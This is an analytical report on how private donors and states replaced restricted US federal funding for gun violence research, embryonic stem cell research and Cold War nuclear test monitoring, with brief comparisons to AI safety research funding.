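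Based on the number of deaths, predicted government funding for gun violence research over the period was $1.4 billion, but the government spent $22 million, or 1.6% of that. Researchers published 1,738 papers, or 4.5% of the predicted 38,897. Sepsis killed about as many people as guns did, yet gun research received about 0.7% as much money as sepsis research. Relative to deaths, gun violence was the least studied of the 30 causes of death and the second worst funded.

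The method assumes that the government studies a cause of death more when it kills more people, as described by The Trace (2017), a news outlet that covers gun violence. This pattern holds on average, but it is a poor guide to what any one subject needs. Congress had never restricted research on falls, yet they were the worst-funded cause of death, and Stark and Shah note that injury research is generally short of money.

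The method also can't separate the effect of the Dickey Amendment from that of the field's small size before it. If the CDC had gone on spending $2.6 million a year from 2004 to 2015, it would have spent about $31 million, roughly 2% of the predicted $1.4 billion. So most of the measured gap would have existed even if Congress had left the old budget alone. The amendment may still have prevented the field from growing the way other health research did in those years, but comparing different diseases in one period can't show how much growth it prevented.

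Comparisons over time come closer to answering that. In *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues (2013) compared papers on guns and young people with papers on other leading causes of death, and found that the gun papers increased less than expected between 1991 and 2010. A later study, supported by the gun control group Everytown for Gun Safety, covered gun research since 1960. Everytown announced the result under the headline *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016), while Gurrey describes the same study as finding a plateau from 1999 to 2012. Both descriptions could be right if the 64% is adjusted for growth in scientific publishing as a whole, but the plateau is the safer description of how many papers appeared.

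### Who stepped in, and when

The most important private funder, the Chicago-based Joyce Foundation, started its gun violence programme in 1993, three years before the amendment. Over the next 25 years it gave $32 million in research grants, about a third of the programme's spending, according to its *25 Years of Gun Violence Prevention Research Grant Making*. That averages about $1.3 million a year, half of what the CDC had been spending. The foundation would presumably have given some of this money even without the amendment, so not all of it counts as a replacement for CDC funding.

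Other donors took much longer. Joyce and several other foundations set up the Fund for a Safer Future in 2011, fifteen years after the amendment. The Hewlett Foundation's *New Venture Fund*, a grant record from July 2013, shows $1 million for two years of research through the Fund for a Safer Future. The grant was awarded seven months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut.

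The largest private commitment followed the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of the former hedge fund manager John Arnold and his wife Laura, gave $20 million over five years to start the National Collaborative on Gun Violence Research, which the research organisation RAND runs. The founders hoped to raise another $30 million, which would have brought the total above federal spending on the subject, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. A year later the Arnolds were still the only donors, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With Funding in Scant Supply, a Grantmaker Steps up Big Time*. Others, including the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, joined later, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. The Arnolds' gift averaged $4 million a year, which after inflation is about what the CDC had lost 22 years earlier.

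State governments also replaced some of the lost federal money. California's legislature approved a gun violence research centre in 2016, and it opened the next year at the University of California, Davis, under the emergency physician Garen Wintemute. It was the first such centre with state funding, and could use California's records on guns and violence. New Jersey and Washington also set up publicly funded centres.

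Gurrey's thesis gives the best measure of how the researchers got by. It covers 812 articles on gun violence that appeared in health journals from 2000 to 2019. Of these, 453 named at least one source of funding:

| Source of funding | Articles | Share of the 453 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and other nonprofits | 238 | 52.5% |
| Federal government | 232 | 51.2% |
| Universities | 75 | 16.6% |
| State and local government | 34 | 7.5% |
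| Other | 38 | 8.4% |

The shares total more than 100% because many articles had several funders. Joyce supported 124 of the articles, more than half of those with philanthropic funding, so the field depended on one donor about as heavily as AI safety research now depends on Coefficient Giving. The table counts articles, not dollars, and leaves out criminology journals, where researchers with Justice Department grants were more likely to publish.

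Output grew from a low of 11 articles in 2008 to 162 in 2019, before the new federal money could have had any effect. But the share of articles that named a funder fell from 87.5% in 2000 to 55.6% in 2019. Gurrey suggests that mass shootings drew in researchers who kept their costs down by analysing public data. Such studies are useful, but they are limited to questions for which data already exist.

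### What the foundations could not supply

In the 1990s the Joyce Foundation and six others tried to fill the largest gap in the data by paying for a system at Harvard to record every violent death in the country and its circumstances. The CDC has run it since 2002 as the National Violent Death Reporting System. When the Stanford Social Innovation Review described the system some years later, it covered only 18 states, though Congress had just raised its budget from $3.1 million to $11.2 million. In 2018 Congress provided enough money to extend it to the whole country (Brain Injury Association of America, 2018).

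The foundations could pay a university to design the system and show that it worked. Running it was harder, because each state keeps its own death records, and someone has to obtain and standardise them every year to track trends. A federal agency with a permanent budget is better suited to that than a foundation that reviews its priorities every few years. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*, a paper on what gun researchers need, cites a source that describes the data left by the years without funding as "disordered and highly segmented" and useful only for narrow studies.

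The cost was also more than the donors could cover. According to the Joyce Foundation, an analysis it published with Arnold Ventures estimated that adequate research and data systems would require $587–639 million in federal money over five years. Joyce's research grants over 25 years total about a twentieth of that. According to an article on the Arnold Ventures website, philanthropy can never come close to the breadth and depth of funding the federal government could provide.

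The field also lacked steady careers. Hewlett's grant lasted two years and the Arnolds' gift five, but a young scientist choosing a speciality has to think about the next thirty, so many chose other subjects. Wintemute once said that only about a dozen people in the country specialised in gun violence research, and he put more than $1 million of his own money into his work. Gurrey found articles by four researchers who had funded their own studies. According to The Trace (2025), once federal grants resumed, a more varied group of scholars entered the field and studied regions and prevention methods that earlier work had neglected.

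### From a grant to state policy

The Joyce Foundation says it has funded gun research at Johns Hopkins University since 1993. One result was a series of studies on permit-to-purchase laws, which require gun buyers to first get a permit from the police or another public authority, usually by applying in person. In most states, buyers can go straight to a gun shop, where the dealer runs a background check.

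Connecticut began requiring permits for handguns in 1995 and Missouri stopped in 2007, so researchers could compare gun deaths before and after each change with deaths in other states. Nina Vinik, who ran Joyce's gun programme, told Media Impact Funders that the Johns Hopkins work shows that permit laws and background checks reduce gun deaths. This kind of evidence is less conclusive than "shows" implies, because few states have changed their permit laws, other conditions in those states changed at the same time, and the estimate depends on which states serve as the comparison. The researchers relied on death records that public agencies collect, so the donors paid for only part of what the studies needed.

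Maryland, where Johns Hopkins is based, introduced a licence for handgun buyers in 2013, and Delaware and Washington have since passed permit laws. Supporters of such laws could cite the research as evidence. But Maryland acted within months of the Sandy Hook shooting, and Democrats controlled all three legislatures, so it is hard to say how much the studies contributed.

The steps from research to policy are easier to follow in Pennsylvania, though they led to an administrative change rather than a new law. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a campaign group called the Educational Fund to Stop Gun Violence worked with mental health experts and found that a history of violence and the abuse of drugs or alcohol predicted violence much better than mental illness alone. Joyce then focused on improving background checks and supported CeaseFire PA, which lobbied the state government.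 Vinik credits that lobbying for the governor's decision to send 600,000 mental health records to the federal database, so that gun dealers elsewhere could identify buyers whom the law already barred. The change may well have been useful, but it followed only loosely from the research, which had found mental illness alone to be a weak predictor.

### Donors with policy aims

In Pennsylvania the same foundation supported the policy work and the lobbying, and critics object to that combination. A presentation by the Joyce Foundation (2023) lists research among the programme's purposes, along with policies to make guns less accessible and lawsuits to defend gun laws. Joyce's grantees include Harvard and the University of Michigan, but also Brady, Everytown and Giffords, which campaign for gun control. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of such donors, classifies Joyce's spending as gun control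 grants. The Johns Hopkins centre does advocacy as well as research, and in 2022 it merged with the Educational Fund to Stop Gun Violence.

A donor can influence a field by choosing which studies to fund, even if it never interferes with their results. A foundation that wants fewer dangerous people to have guns may pay for ten studies of the risks of gun ownership and none of self-defence. Even if all ten were sound, the literature would still be skewed towards the risks.

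Researchers can respond to concerns about bias by pointing out that journals review their work and that much of the data is public, so a sceptic can repeat the analysis. About half of the funded articles in Gurrey's count also had federal support. These answers address bias within a study better than bias in the choice of questions. Arnold Ventures' arrangement does more to reduce bias in the choice of questions, because its money goes through RAND to projects on subjects as different as criminal gun markets and gun-free zones. Readers also need to know who paid for the research, but 240 of Gurrey's 812 articles gave no funding information.

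Public funders have preferences too. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, a study of federal grants from 2020 to 2022, found that health agencies were more likely than justice and science agencies to fund work on suicide and less likely to fund work on mass shootings. A field with several kinds of funder is less exposed to the interests of any one of them. Congress meant to keep public money away from advocacy, but it drove the CDC out of the field and left researchers more dependent on donors who also fund advocacy.

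### The return of federal money, and the cuts of 2025

Congress took seven years after the Sandy Hook shooting to restore the funding. President Obama directed the CDC to study gun violence in January 2013, but Congress provided no money for it. A spending bill in December 2015 contained language to reverse the restriction, but the final law left it out. Three emergency physicians expressed their dismay in *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* (Betz, Ranney and Wintemute, 2016). In 2018 Congress stated that the Dickey Amendment allowed research, but again provided no money. Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins told Mother Jones that he would celebrate when he saw actual dollars.

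Congress provided $25 million for gun violence research in the fiscal year 2020 budget, split evenly between the CDC and NIH (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2019). It has provided the same amount every year since, about six times the yearly value of the Arnolds' gift. The Trace counted more than $137 million in federal spending on gun research from 2020 to the start of 2025, compared with nearly $25 million in the five years before. The Dickey Amendment remains in force and still forbids the CDC to promote gun control.

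The second Trump administration disrupted the research without waiting for Congress to change the budget. In March 2025 NIH ended a five-year project on preventing gun violence in Asian American households after 18 months. Truthout reports that its leader, Wu, a nursing professor at Eastern Michigan University, learned that the work "no longer effectuates agency priorities". In April the Department of Health and Human Services cut about 10,000 jobs, including entire teams at the CDC's injury centre, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Gun violence prevention efforts and research the Trump admin has targeted*. The centre's violence prevention division lost an estimated three-quarters of its staff. Dozens of people also left the unit behind the CDC's public database of gun deaths and injuries, according to the University of Michigan, citing The Trace. The layoffs therefore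 affected the national data, which foundations had been least able to provide. The White House budget office also froze the CDC's money for gun research until August.

For fiscal year 2026, the president asked Congress to give the CDC nothing for gun research, and the House's bill also included no money for it. The final law, passed in February 2026, kept $12.5 million each for the CDC and the NIH, according to *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. Senators had asked the CDC to ensure that the projects were "ideologically and politically unbiased". The total has stayed at $25 million for seven budgets while prices have risen.

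As at NSF, money in the budget may still reach researchers late. Texas Public Radio's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) reports such complaints about restored health research funds, though not specifically about gun research. In October, physician Jeremy Faust's *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again* (2026) reported that the administration had again asked for deep cuts at the CDC and predicted that Congress would refuse. Even if Congress does, the agency will have to replace the staff it dismissed before it can collect and check gun data as it did in 2024.

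## US stem cell research under the federal limits of 2001 to 2009

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cells that laboratories had already created. By the spring of 2004 private donors had paid for a large new supply of cells, and that November California's voters approved $3 billion of state money for the research. In gun research, by comparison, most new donors took fifteen years or more to appear. Despite the new money, American stem cell research fell well behind for several years, and by 2007 only the leading universities had almost fully recovered.

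### What the rule allowed

Stem cells can copy themselves and produce more specialised cells. The stem cells in an adult's blood produce blood cells, but those from a human embryo a few days old can develop into any of the body's 200 or more cell types. Scientists hoped to use these embryonic stem cells to study early development and grow replacement tissue for patients. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Cells from a single embryo can keep dividing in the laboratory as a "line", and scientists can send samples of a line to colleagues. Many people opposed the research because starting a line destroys the embryo.

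The Dickey-Wicker Amendment had already barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so Thomson relied on money from Geron, a biotechnology company. The Clinton administration later concluded that the ban covered making a stem cell line but not studying one, and in August 2000 NIH invited grant applications. The Bush administration put those applications on hold before NIH had awarded any grants (Furman, Murray and Stern, *Growing Stem Cells*, 2012).

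Bush's compromise let federal grants pay for research on stem cell lines that existed when he announced it, but not for making new lines or studying any made later. He put no limits on private, state or local money. The rule allowed the first federal grants for this research, so it was not strictly a budget cut, but it excluded the newer lines that scientists most wanted. They lost funding they had expected, and the estimates of the damage compare their work with what they might have done under a more generous policy.

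Bush said more than 60 embryonic stem cell lines existed, but the Biophysical Society's *Stem Cell Research* puts the number available for federally funded work at 21. Laboratories had grown most of the older lines on mouse cells, and the resulting contamination made them poorly suited to treating patients. In 2005 the federal government spent about $550 million on all stem cell research, of which about $24 million went to work on human embryonic cells.

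### New cell lines and second laboratories

In March 2004 Douglas Melton and his colleagues at Harvard announced that they had created 17 new lines, almost as many as the government supported in the whole country. Their money came from private sources, including Harvard and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large medical research charity. Cowan, Klimanskaya and colleagues (2004) explain in *Derivation of embryonic stem-cell lines from human blastocysts* that the team wanted cells that other laboratories could grow, freeze and thaw using simple procedures.

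Harvard offered the stem cell lines free of charge to hundreds of American scientists, according to California Healthline's *Harvard Scientists Create 17 New Stem Cell Lines, Will Allow Free Access*. The donors' money therefore supported much more research, because they paid once to create a line and every laboratory that received it could grow more cells from it.

Melton's cell lines were free, but scientists who received them could not study them with federal grants or simply add them to a laboratory that ran on such grants. Anyone working on both permitted and excluded lines had to keep two physically and organisationally separate laboratories. University scientists normally share incubators, microscopes and technicians between projects, so donors had to pay for a second set of equipment, and often more staff, before the first experiment.

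The neuroscientist Fred Gage, of the Salk Institute in San Diego, told The Scientist that he was "limiting my effort in this field" because it took time and resources from his other work. The magazine's article *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* lists fundraising, staff, equipment and supplies among the burdens. Gage worked at a well-known private institute, and a scientist at a less wealthy university, without a fundraising office or spare rooms, would have had even more reason to choose another subject.

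Harvard had enough money for several of its professors to keep separate laboratories for the stem cell lines excluded from federal funding. It founded the Harvard Stem Cell Institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given the institute about $50 million. The institute's grants to researchers rose from nearly $1.8 million in 2005 to $15.6 million in 2009, including part of a five-year, $25 million grant from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Cornell, Johns Hopkins, Stanford, UCLA and the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre also received private pledges of more than $10 million each. Nobody kept a full account of this money, but Furman and his co-authors judge that private funding roughly equalled federal funding in the years after the 2001 rule.

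Stem cell research was easier to fund privately than gun violence research. It offered hope of treating diseases such as diabetes, so patients' families and drug companies had their own reasons to pay for it. The field was also small enough that a few rich universities and their donors could match a federal programme of about $24 million a year, whereas gun research needed far more than its donors could give.

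### Money from the states

The largest sum came from a state government. In November 2004 Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research, to be spent over about ten years by a new state agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM). This averages about $300 million a year, more than ten times what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin also authorised money for research or laboratories. Louisiana, by contrast, banned all research use of embryos, so scientists' prospects came to depend on their state as well as their university.

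The states were slow to pay out the money they had promised. New Jersey was the first to fund research projects, in December 2005, more than four years after Bush's announcement. Lawsuits held up California's bonds until 2007, and in that year researchers had still received only a small part of the money that states had approved. Private donors therefore mattered most in the early years, even though the states had promised far more.

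The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the federal limits may have increased total funding for the field by prompting states, companies and philanthropists to act. This is plausible over the whole period, since Californians would have had much less reason to borrow $3 billion if NIH had been funding the research freely. But most of that money came late and stayed in California, so it did little for a scientist in Ohio who needed a grant in 2002.

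### How far American research fell behind

To measure the effect of the rule, Furman and his co-authors needed to estimate how much research Americans would have done without it. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from a June 2001 NIH report. For each year up to 2007, they counted the papers citing these 16, with separate counts for American and foreign authors. Scientists who build on a discovery normally cite it, so the counts give a rough measure of how much research followed in the United States and abroad.

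Other countries were expanding their science anyway, so a fall in the American share would not by itself prove that the rule did harm. The economists therefore used 51 papers on RNA interference, a process cells use to switch off particular genes, as a comparison. American scientists had pioneered both this field and stem cell research, both took off in 1998, and biologists thought them similarly promising. Few laboratories could easily switch from one to the other, and the government had put no special limits on RNA interference.

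The calculation measures how much more American output fell, relative to foreign output, in stem cell research than in RNA interference. Suppose that Americans and foreigners both published 100 papers a year in each field before 2001. If Americans later published 60 stem cell papers for every 100 foreign ones, but still matched foreigners in RNA interference, the shortfall would be 40%. If the American share had fallen equally in both fields, the estimated effect of the rule would be zero.

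The study puts the actual shortfall at 35–40%. In its main estimates, American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. The worst single year was 2003. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 16 founding papers, the study could have missed a moderate gap.

Over the whole period, the shortfall averaged about 33% at the 25 highest-ranked American universities and 46% at other American institutions. The top universities recovered almost fully after 2003, but the others had recovered only partly by 2007. The study's interviews with scientists suggest that researchers at institutions that could raise private money were able to get round the rule, while those who depended more on federal grants could not. The timing also fits this explanation, since the recovery began in 2004, before the states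 had paid out much.

American researchers could also get around the federal limits by leaving work on excluded cell lines to partners in countries with more permissive rules, such as Britain, Israel and Singapore. The number of papers written only by Americans fell the most, while the number written by Americans and foreigners together fell in 2001 but not significantly after that. Some of the money that appears to be private replacement funding may therefore have come from other governments.

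The rule is unlikely to explain the figure for 2001. Bush announced it in August, and the authors estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most of that year's papers must have come from work already under way. They attribute the early decline to uncertainty after the 2000 election about whether the new president would fund the research at all. That may be right, but a 51% drop within a year of the election is surprisingly fast, and it may partly reflect another difference between the two fields.

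The result also depends on which research the stem cell papers are compared with. It was similar when the comparison was with other papers from the same journals. When the comparison was with research on adult and animal stem cells, a clear American shortfall appeared only in 2002 and 2003. The paper calls this a poor comparison because many laboratories worked with several kinds of stem cell and could move to an unrestricted kind. If scientists did move, the rule changed what they studied more than it stopped them working. A field that loses people in this way may find it hard to get them back.

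### When private money replaces federal grants

Stem cells were an unusually attractive subject, but economists have also studied what happens to individual researchers across many fields when federal funding falls. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), by Babina, He and colleagues, opens with an example from computing. In 2004 the government cut the Pentagon's DARPA funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, and gave the growth of corporate funding as one reason. The economists wanted to know whether corporate funding achieves the same results as federal funding.

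The study used records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, including the names of everyone each grant paid. It linked these people to patents, papers in biomedical journals and confidential tax records showing where they worked. The final sample had about 18,000 people, including professors, students and support staff.

The economists looked for sudden funding cuts that had little to do with how good the researchers were or how promising their field was. Comparing well-funded researchers with poorly funded ones would mislead, because better researchers win more grants and promising fields attract more money. The economists found 61 narrow federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year after two fairly stable years, and later returned to its old level. Agencies often made such cuts because they needed the money for something else. The economists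 compared about 1,300 people in the sample who had received most of their funding from one of these programmes with 16,700 people whose programmes had never had such a cut.

The cuts were temporary, but the affected researchers lost federal funding for years. Compared with the others, their results changed as follows:

| Outcome | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Federal funding | down 28% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | up 29% |
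| Total funding | down 14% |
| Papers in biomedical journals | down 15% |
| Papers on basic research | down 26% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent in a given year | roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding or joining a brand-new high-tech company | down about 80% |
| Chance of working at a university | down about 30% |

Private money replaced only part of what the researchers lost. Federal grants had supplied about 80% of their funding, so losing 28% of that money would by itself have cut their total funding by about 22%. The total fell by 14%, which suggests, very roughly, that other sources replaced a third of the loss. Private funding rose by 29%, but it had been a small part of their budgets.

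Researchers also published fewer papers in leading journals and fewer highly cited ones, and most of the extra patents had little influence on later inventions. Babina and her colleagues attribute this mainly to the terms of the funding. A federal grant usually leaves researchers free to publish or to start a company, but companies write contracts that give them broad rights to the results. Of the researchers' patents that companies owned, more than 40% belonged to a company that had funded the research, compared with 1.6% if funders and owners had matched at random.

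Patents and new companies were both rare in the sample, so a few cases can produce a large percentage change. In an average year, only about 0.23% of the people were inventors on a patent, and about the same proportion founded or joined a new high-tech company. The result for papers covers only biomedicine and varies widely from year to year, though the fall in highly cited work is clearer. The economists also checked whether the affected fields were simply running out of good ideas. If they had been, companies in the same areas should have patented less and founded fewer start-ups after the cuts, but they did not.

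The main difficulty in applying this study to AI safety is that its "private" funding includes both companies and nonprofits. A company that pays for research on its own products may want to own the results. Foundations more often want researchers to publish, so a field with Coefficient Giving as its main donor might see less of the shift towards patents, though the study can't show how much less. The concern applies more directly to money from AI companies, whose contracts may determine who can use a safety method or read about a failure.

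The data also end well before the NSF terminations of 2025, which may do more immediate damage than the cuts in the study. Researchers who had won a grant in the two years before a cut lost much less federal funding than those with older grants, because they did not yet need a new one. Terminations remove that protection because they can stop a project halfway through.

### From voluntary guidelines to federal rules

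The federal limits also left a gap in oversight. American universities follow many research rules because their federal grants require it, and scientists using private money to study the excluded lines had few rules written for their work. The National Academies, private nonprofit institutions that advise the government under a charter from Congress, wrote guidelines for these scientists without government involvement. *Guidelines Released for Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005) lists the Academies as the main funder and two private foundations, Ellison and Greenwall, as additional supporters.

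The guidelines asked every institution doing this research to set up a committee of scientists, lawyers, ethicists and members of the public to review it. Embryo donors had to give informed consent, could withdraw it until scientists had made a cell line, and could not receive payment. Researchers could not grow an embryo for more than 14 days or breed any animal that had received human embryonic stem cells. Compliance was voluntary, but the guidelines urged private funders and journals to require it.

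There was some risk that scientists and their donors would write lenient rules for themselves. Richard Hynes, one of the committee's two chairs, was an HHMI investigator, and HHMI had helped to pay for Melton's lines. It also joined the two foundations in funding a 2007 update to the guidelines (National Academies, 2007). But the committee included specialists in law and ethics, and its other chair, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, said the guidelines would often demand more than existing law. Strict rules also served the scientists' interests, since a scandal over consent could have reduced their public support.

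Most major American research institutions adopted the guidelines in whole or in large part. States including California, Connecticut, Massachusetts, New York and Maryland used them as a template for their own regulations (National Academies, 2010). These states were beginning to fund the research and needed rules quickly, so the obvious starting point was a detailed text that universities already followed.

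On 9 March 2009 President Obama lifted the Bush limits and told NIH to write new rules after reviewing its own guidance and other widely recognised guidelines. NIH published a draft in April, received nearly 49,000 comments, and put the final version into effect on 7 July. The NIH requirements for donors' consent closely resembled those of the Academies and of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose own guidelines had closely followed the Academies'.

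The Academies were describing their own influence, but others saw the same resemblance. SSTI, an organisation that promotes regional technology development, reported that the final rules brought NIH closer to the Academies' recommendations. In *NIH human embryonic stem cell guidelines responsive to comments from the research* (2009), California's agency, CIRM, welcomed a framework in line with the Academies' criteria, on which CIRM had based its own policy. NIH departed from the recommendations by not requiring consent from every egg and sperm donor and by refusing to fund research on lines from embryos created for research.

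The guidelines shaped the new rules, but the policy changed because Obama was elected. These detailed standards had already gone through four years of drafting and revision before the government sought any, so NIH could issue its own within four months of Obama's order.

The new rules also let federally funded scientists use older lines created with private money. NIH's draft would have excluded many of them by requiring the new, stricter consent documents, but the final version allowed a committee to judge whether the original consent had been adequate. NIH approved the first lines in December 2009. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment remained in force, however, so private donors or the states still had to pay to create any new line before a federal grant could support research on it.

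## Nuclear arms control research and the foundations that paid for it

Private donors have also paid for research on nuclear arms control, where governments hold all of the weapons and most of the information. In 1986 donors financed American scientists who set up instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site, while the US government refused to join a halt to testing. In 1991 a foundation-funded study helped persuade Congress to spend money on securing Soviet weapons. Governments took over both tasks, but independent researchers still relied on donors. In 2021 one of the largest donors, the MacArthur Foundation, announced that it would leave the field.

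### The dispute over a test ban

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They continued testing underground, partly because the Soviet government would not accept up to five foreign inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it until 1990.

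Seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground, can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away. American opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests argued that this was inadequate because a small test might look like an earthquake, or the Soviets might muffle it by exploding the bomb in a large cavern. Even when distant instruments detected a test, they gave only a rough idea of its yield, the energy the bomb released.

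Seismologists could answer much of this. An explosion produces relatively more high-frequency vibration than an earthquake does. In September 1979, instruments in Norway recorded a distant earthquake and, shortly afterwards, a half-kiloton Soviet test. The earthquake's waves hid the test at the low frequencies normally used to study earthquakes, but the test stood out clearly at slightly higher frequencies. This example comes from *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), by three physicists who took part in the events of the 1980s.

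Caverns did muffle underground nuclear explosions, but less than claimed by some opponents of a test ban, who said a cavern could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. In a 1966 experiment in a Mississippi salt mine, the cavern weakened the low-frequency signal by a factor of about 60 and the high-frequency signal by less, according to Амрамина and Пилипенко (2018), in *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, a Russian history of the joint monitoring project.

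Estimating yield was the harder problem. In 1974, a seismic estimate of 150 kilotons had a 95% confidence range of 75 to 300 kilotons. Geology added to the difficulty. The hard rock of Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out many of its tests, absorbs less of an explosion's energy than the rock of Nevada. A test there produced waves more than twice as large as those from an equal American test at the same distance, so analysts who used a scale made for Nevada would overestimate Soviet yields. The Reagan administration concluded that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 1974 limit, while a number of leading American seismologists thought the Soviet Union had never broken it.

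### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and urged the United States to do the same. According to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), Reagan's officials replied that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and might be cheating with small ones at Semipalatinsk, their main test site, in Kazakhstan. Seismometers in Norway already monitored the other Soviet site, in the Arctic, well enough to make cheating there difficult.

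That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, told von Hippel that the Soviet Union, which had resisted inspections for decades, would let a foreign group put seismometers around its test site at Semipalatinsk. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), was soon working on a similar idea. He had first thought of putting stations around the American test site in Nevada, but expected that nobody would pay to monitor only one side.

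On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. NRDC had no seismologists of its own and hired them from universities, mainly the University of California. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the group's first-year costs at $2.4 million and called the project the group's largest initiative ever.

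Soon after the signing, the NRDC delegation left a meeting of funders in New York with half a million dollars from each of three foundations, according to *Thomas C. Cochran Oral History* (Cochran, 2026). Cochran was recalling events from 40 years earlier and does not name the foundations. But *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a study of foundations' influence on nuclear policy, quotes Jane Wales, a former programme officer at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, who wrote that Carnegie, MacArthur and the W. Alton Jones Foundation all supported NRDC's work on verification. The American team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, six weeks after the agreement.

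The three stations formed a triangle, each 200–300 km from the test site. The scientists began with portable instruments on the surface, then in 1987 installed more sensitive ones in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there was less background noise. They recorded blasts from local mines and set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons to learn how the rock carried vibrations. Amramina and Pilipenko report that, based on these results, three such stations could detect an explosion of about 10 tons, less than a thousandth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet seismologists could locate explosions to within 3–5 km.

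At first there were no Soviet nuclear tests to record, because Gorbachev's halt lasted until the end of 1986. When the team arrived in Moscow with 20 tons of equipment, Soviet officials refused to let them travel to the area around the military test site until Cochran and a Soviet colleague drafted a memorandum stating that recording weapons tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research". The Americans never had access to the site itself. They could show that a few stations nearby would detect a hidden test, but they had no right to keep monitoring if the Soviet Union resumed testing.

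The US government put more obstacles in the way of the Soviet scientists. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised the project publicly. In November 1986 the administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed stations in Nevada unless they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred measuring method. The seismologists chose the station locations from documents instead. The Nevada stations began work in early 1988, and NRDC was able to bring Soviet seismologists there that year.

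For CORRTEX, engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. This hydrodynamic method depends less on distant geology than seismic measurement does, so the administration had a reasonable argument for using it to check the 150-kiloton limit. But it works poorly below about 75 kilotons and requires the testing country to let foreigners within a few hundred metres of the bomb. It could never reveal a hidden test, so it could not help verify a complete ban.

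Other officials were more accommodating. The deputy secretary of state, John Whitehead, wrote a letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the first trip to Moscow. NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, used his connections in the administration to speed up permission to ship the seismometers, according to von Hippel and colleagues. Although the project was private, it still needed the government to allow it to export sensitive equipment and use federal land.

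### From private stations to a treaty

In 1988 the American and Soviet governments held a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. Амрамина and Пилипенко credit the NRDC project with starting the series of joint experiments that included it. The order of events fits their view, but President Reagan had already invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX in Nevada in April 1986, a month before NRDC signed its agreement. In the 1988 experiment the American side also favoured CORRTEX, while the Soviet side favoured seismometers. The experiment owed at least as much to the administration's own proposal as to NRDC's.

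Cochran believed that the administration was insisting on CORRTEX to delay a complete ban. As evidence, he quoted Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official under Reagan, in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran, 1990), which he submitted to a Senate committee. Gaffney had written in 1988 that time spent on such methods would make it easier to "stave off" demands for a comprehensive ban. This shows that at least one senior official saw delay as an advantage, though not that the president did.

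The stations are firmer evidence of NRDC's influence. Under a second agreement, signed in June 1987, NRDC and the Academy began moving their three stations and adding two more. In June 1990 the governments signed a new protocol to the 1974 treaty, which let each side measure the other's larger tests by either method. It named three places where the United States could take seismic measurements: Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk. American scientists had been operating stations at Arti and Obninsk since 1988 under the 1987 agreement. Cochran had a stake in the matter, but the senators reading his comments had the protocol and could check the names.

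The project has a weaker claim to having settled the argument about Soviet cheating. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded from extensive studies of past explosions that Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Specialists in both countries already knew that the rock in Kazakhstan and Nevada differed. Амрамина and Пилипенко, who both have ties to the institute that supplied the Soviet scientists, concede that the project produced little fundamentally new science. They say its main value was showing politicians and the public what seismology could do. Their concession is credible because those ties gave them good reason to play up the scientific results.

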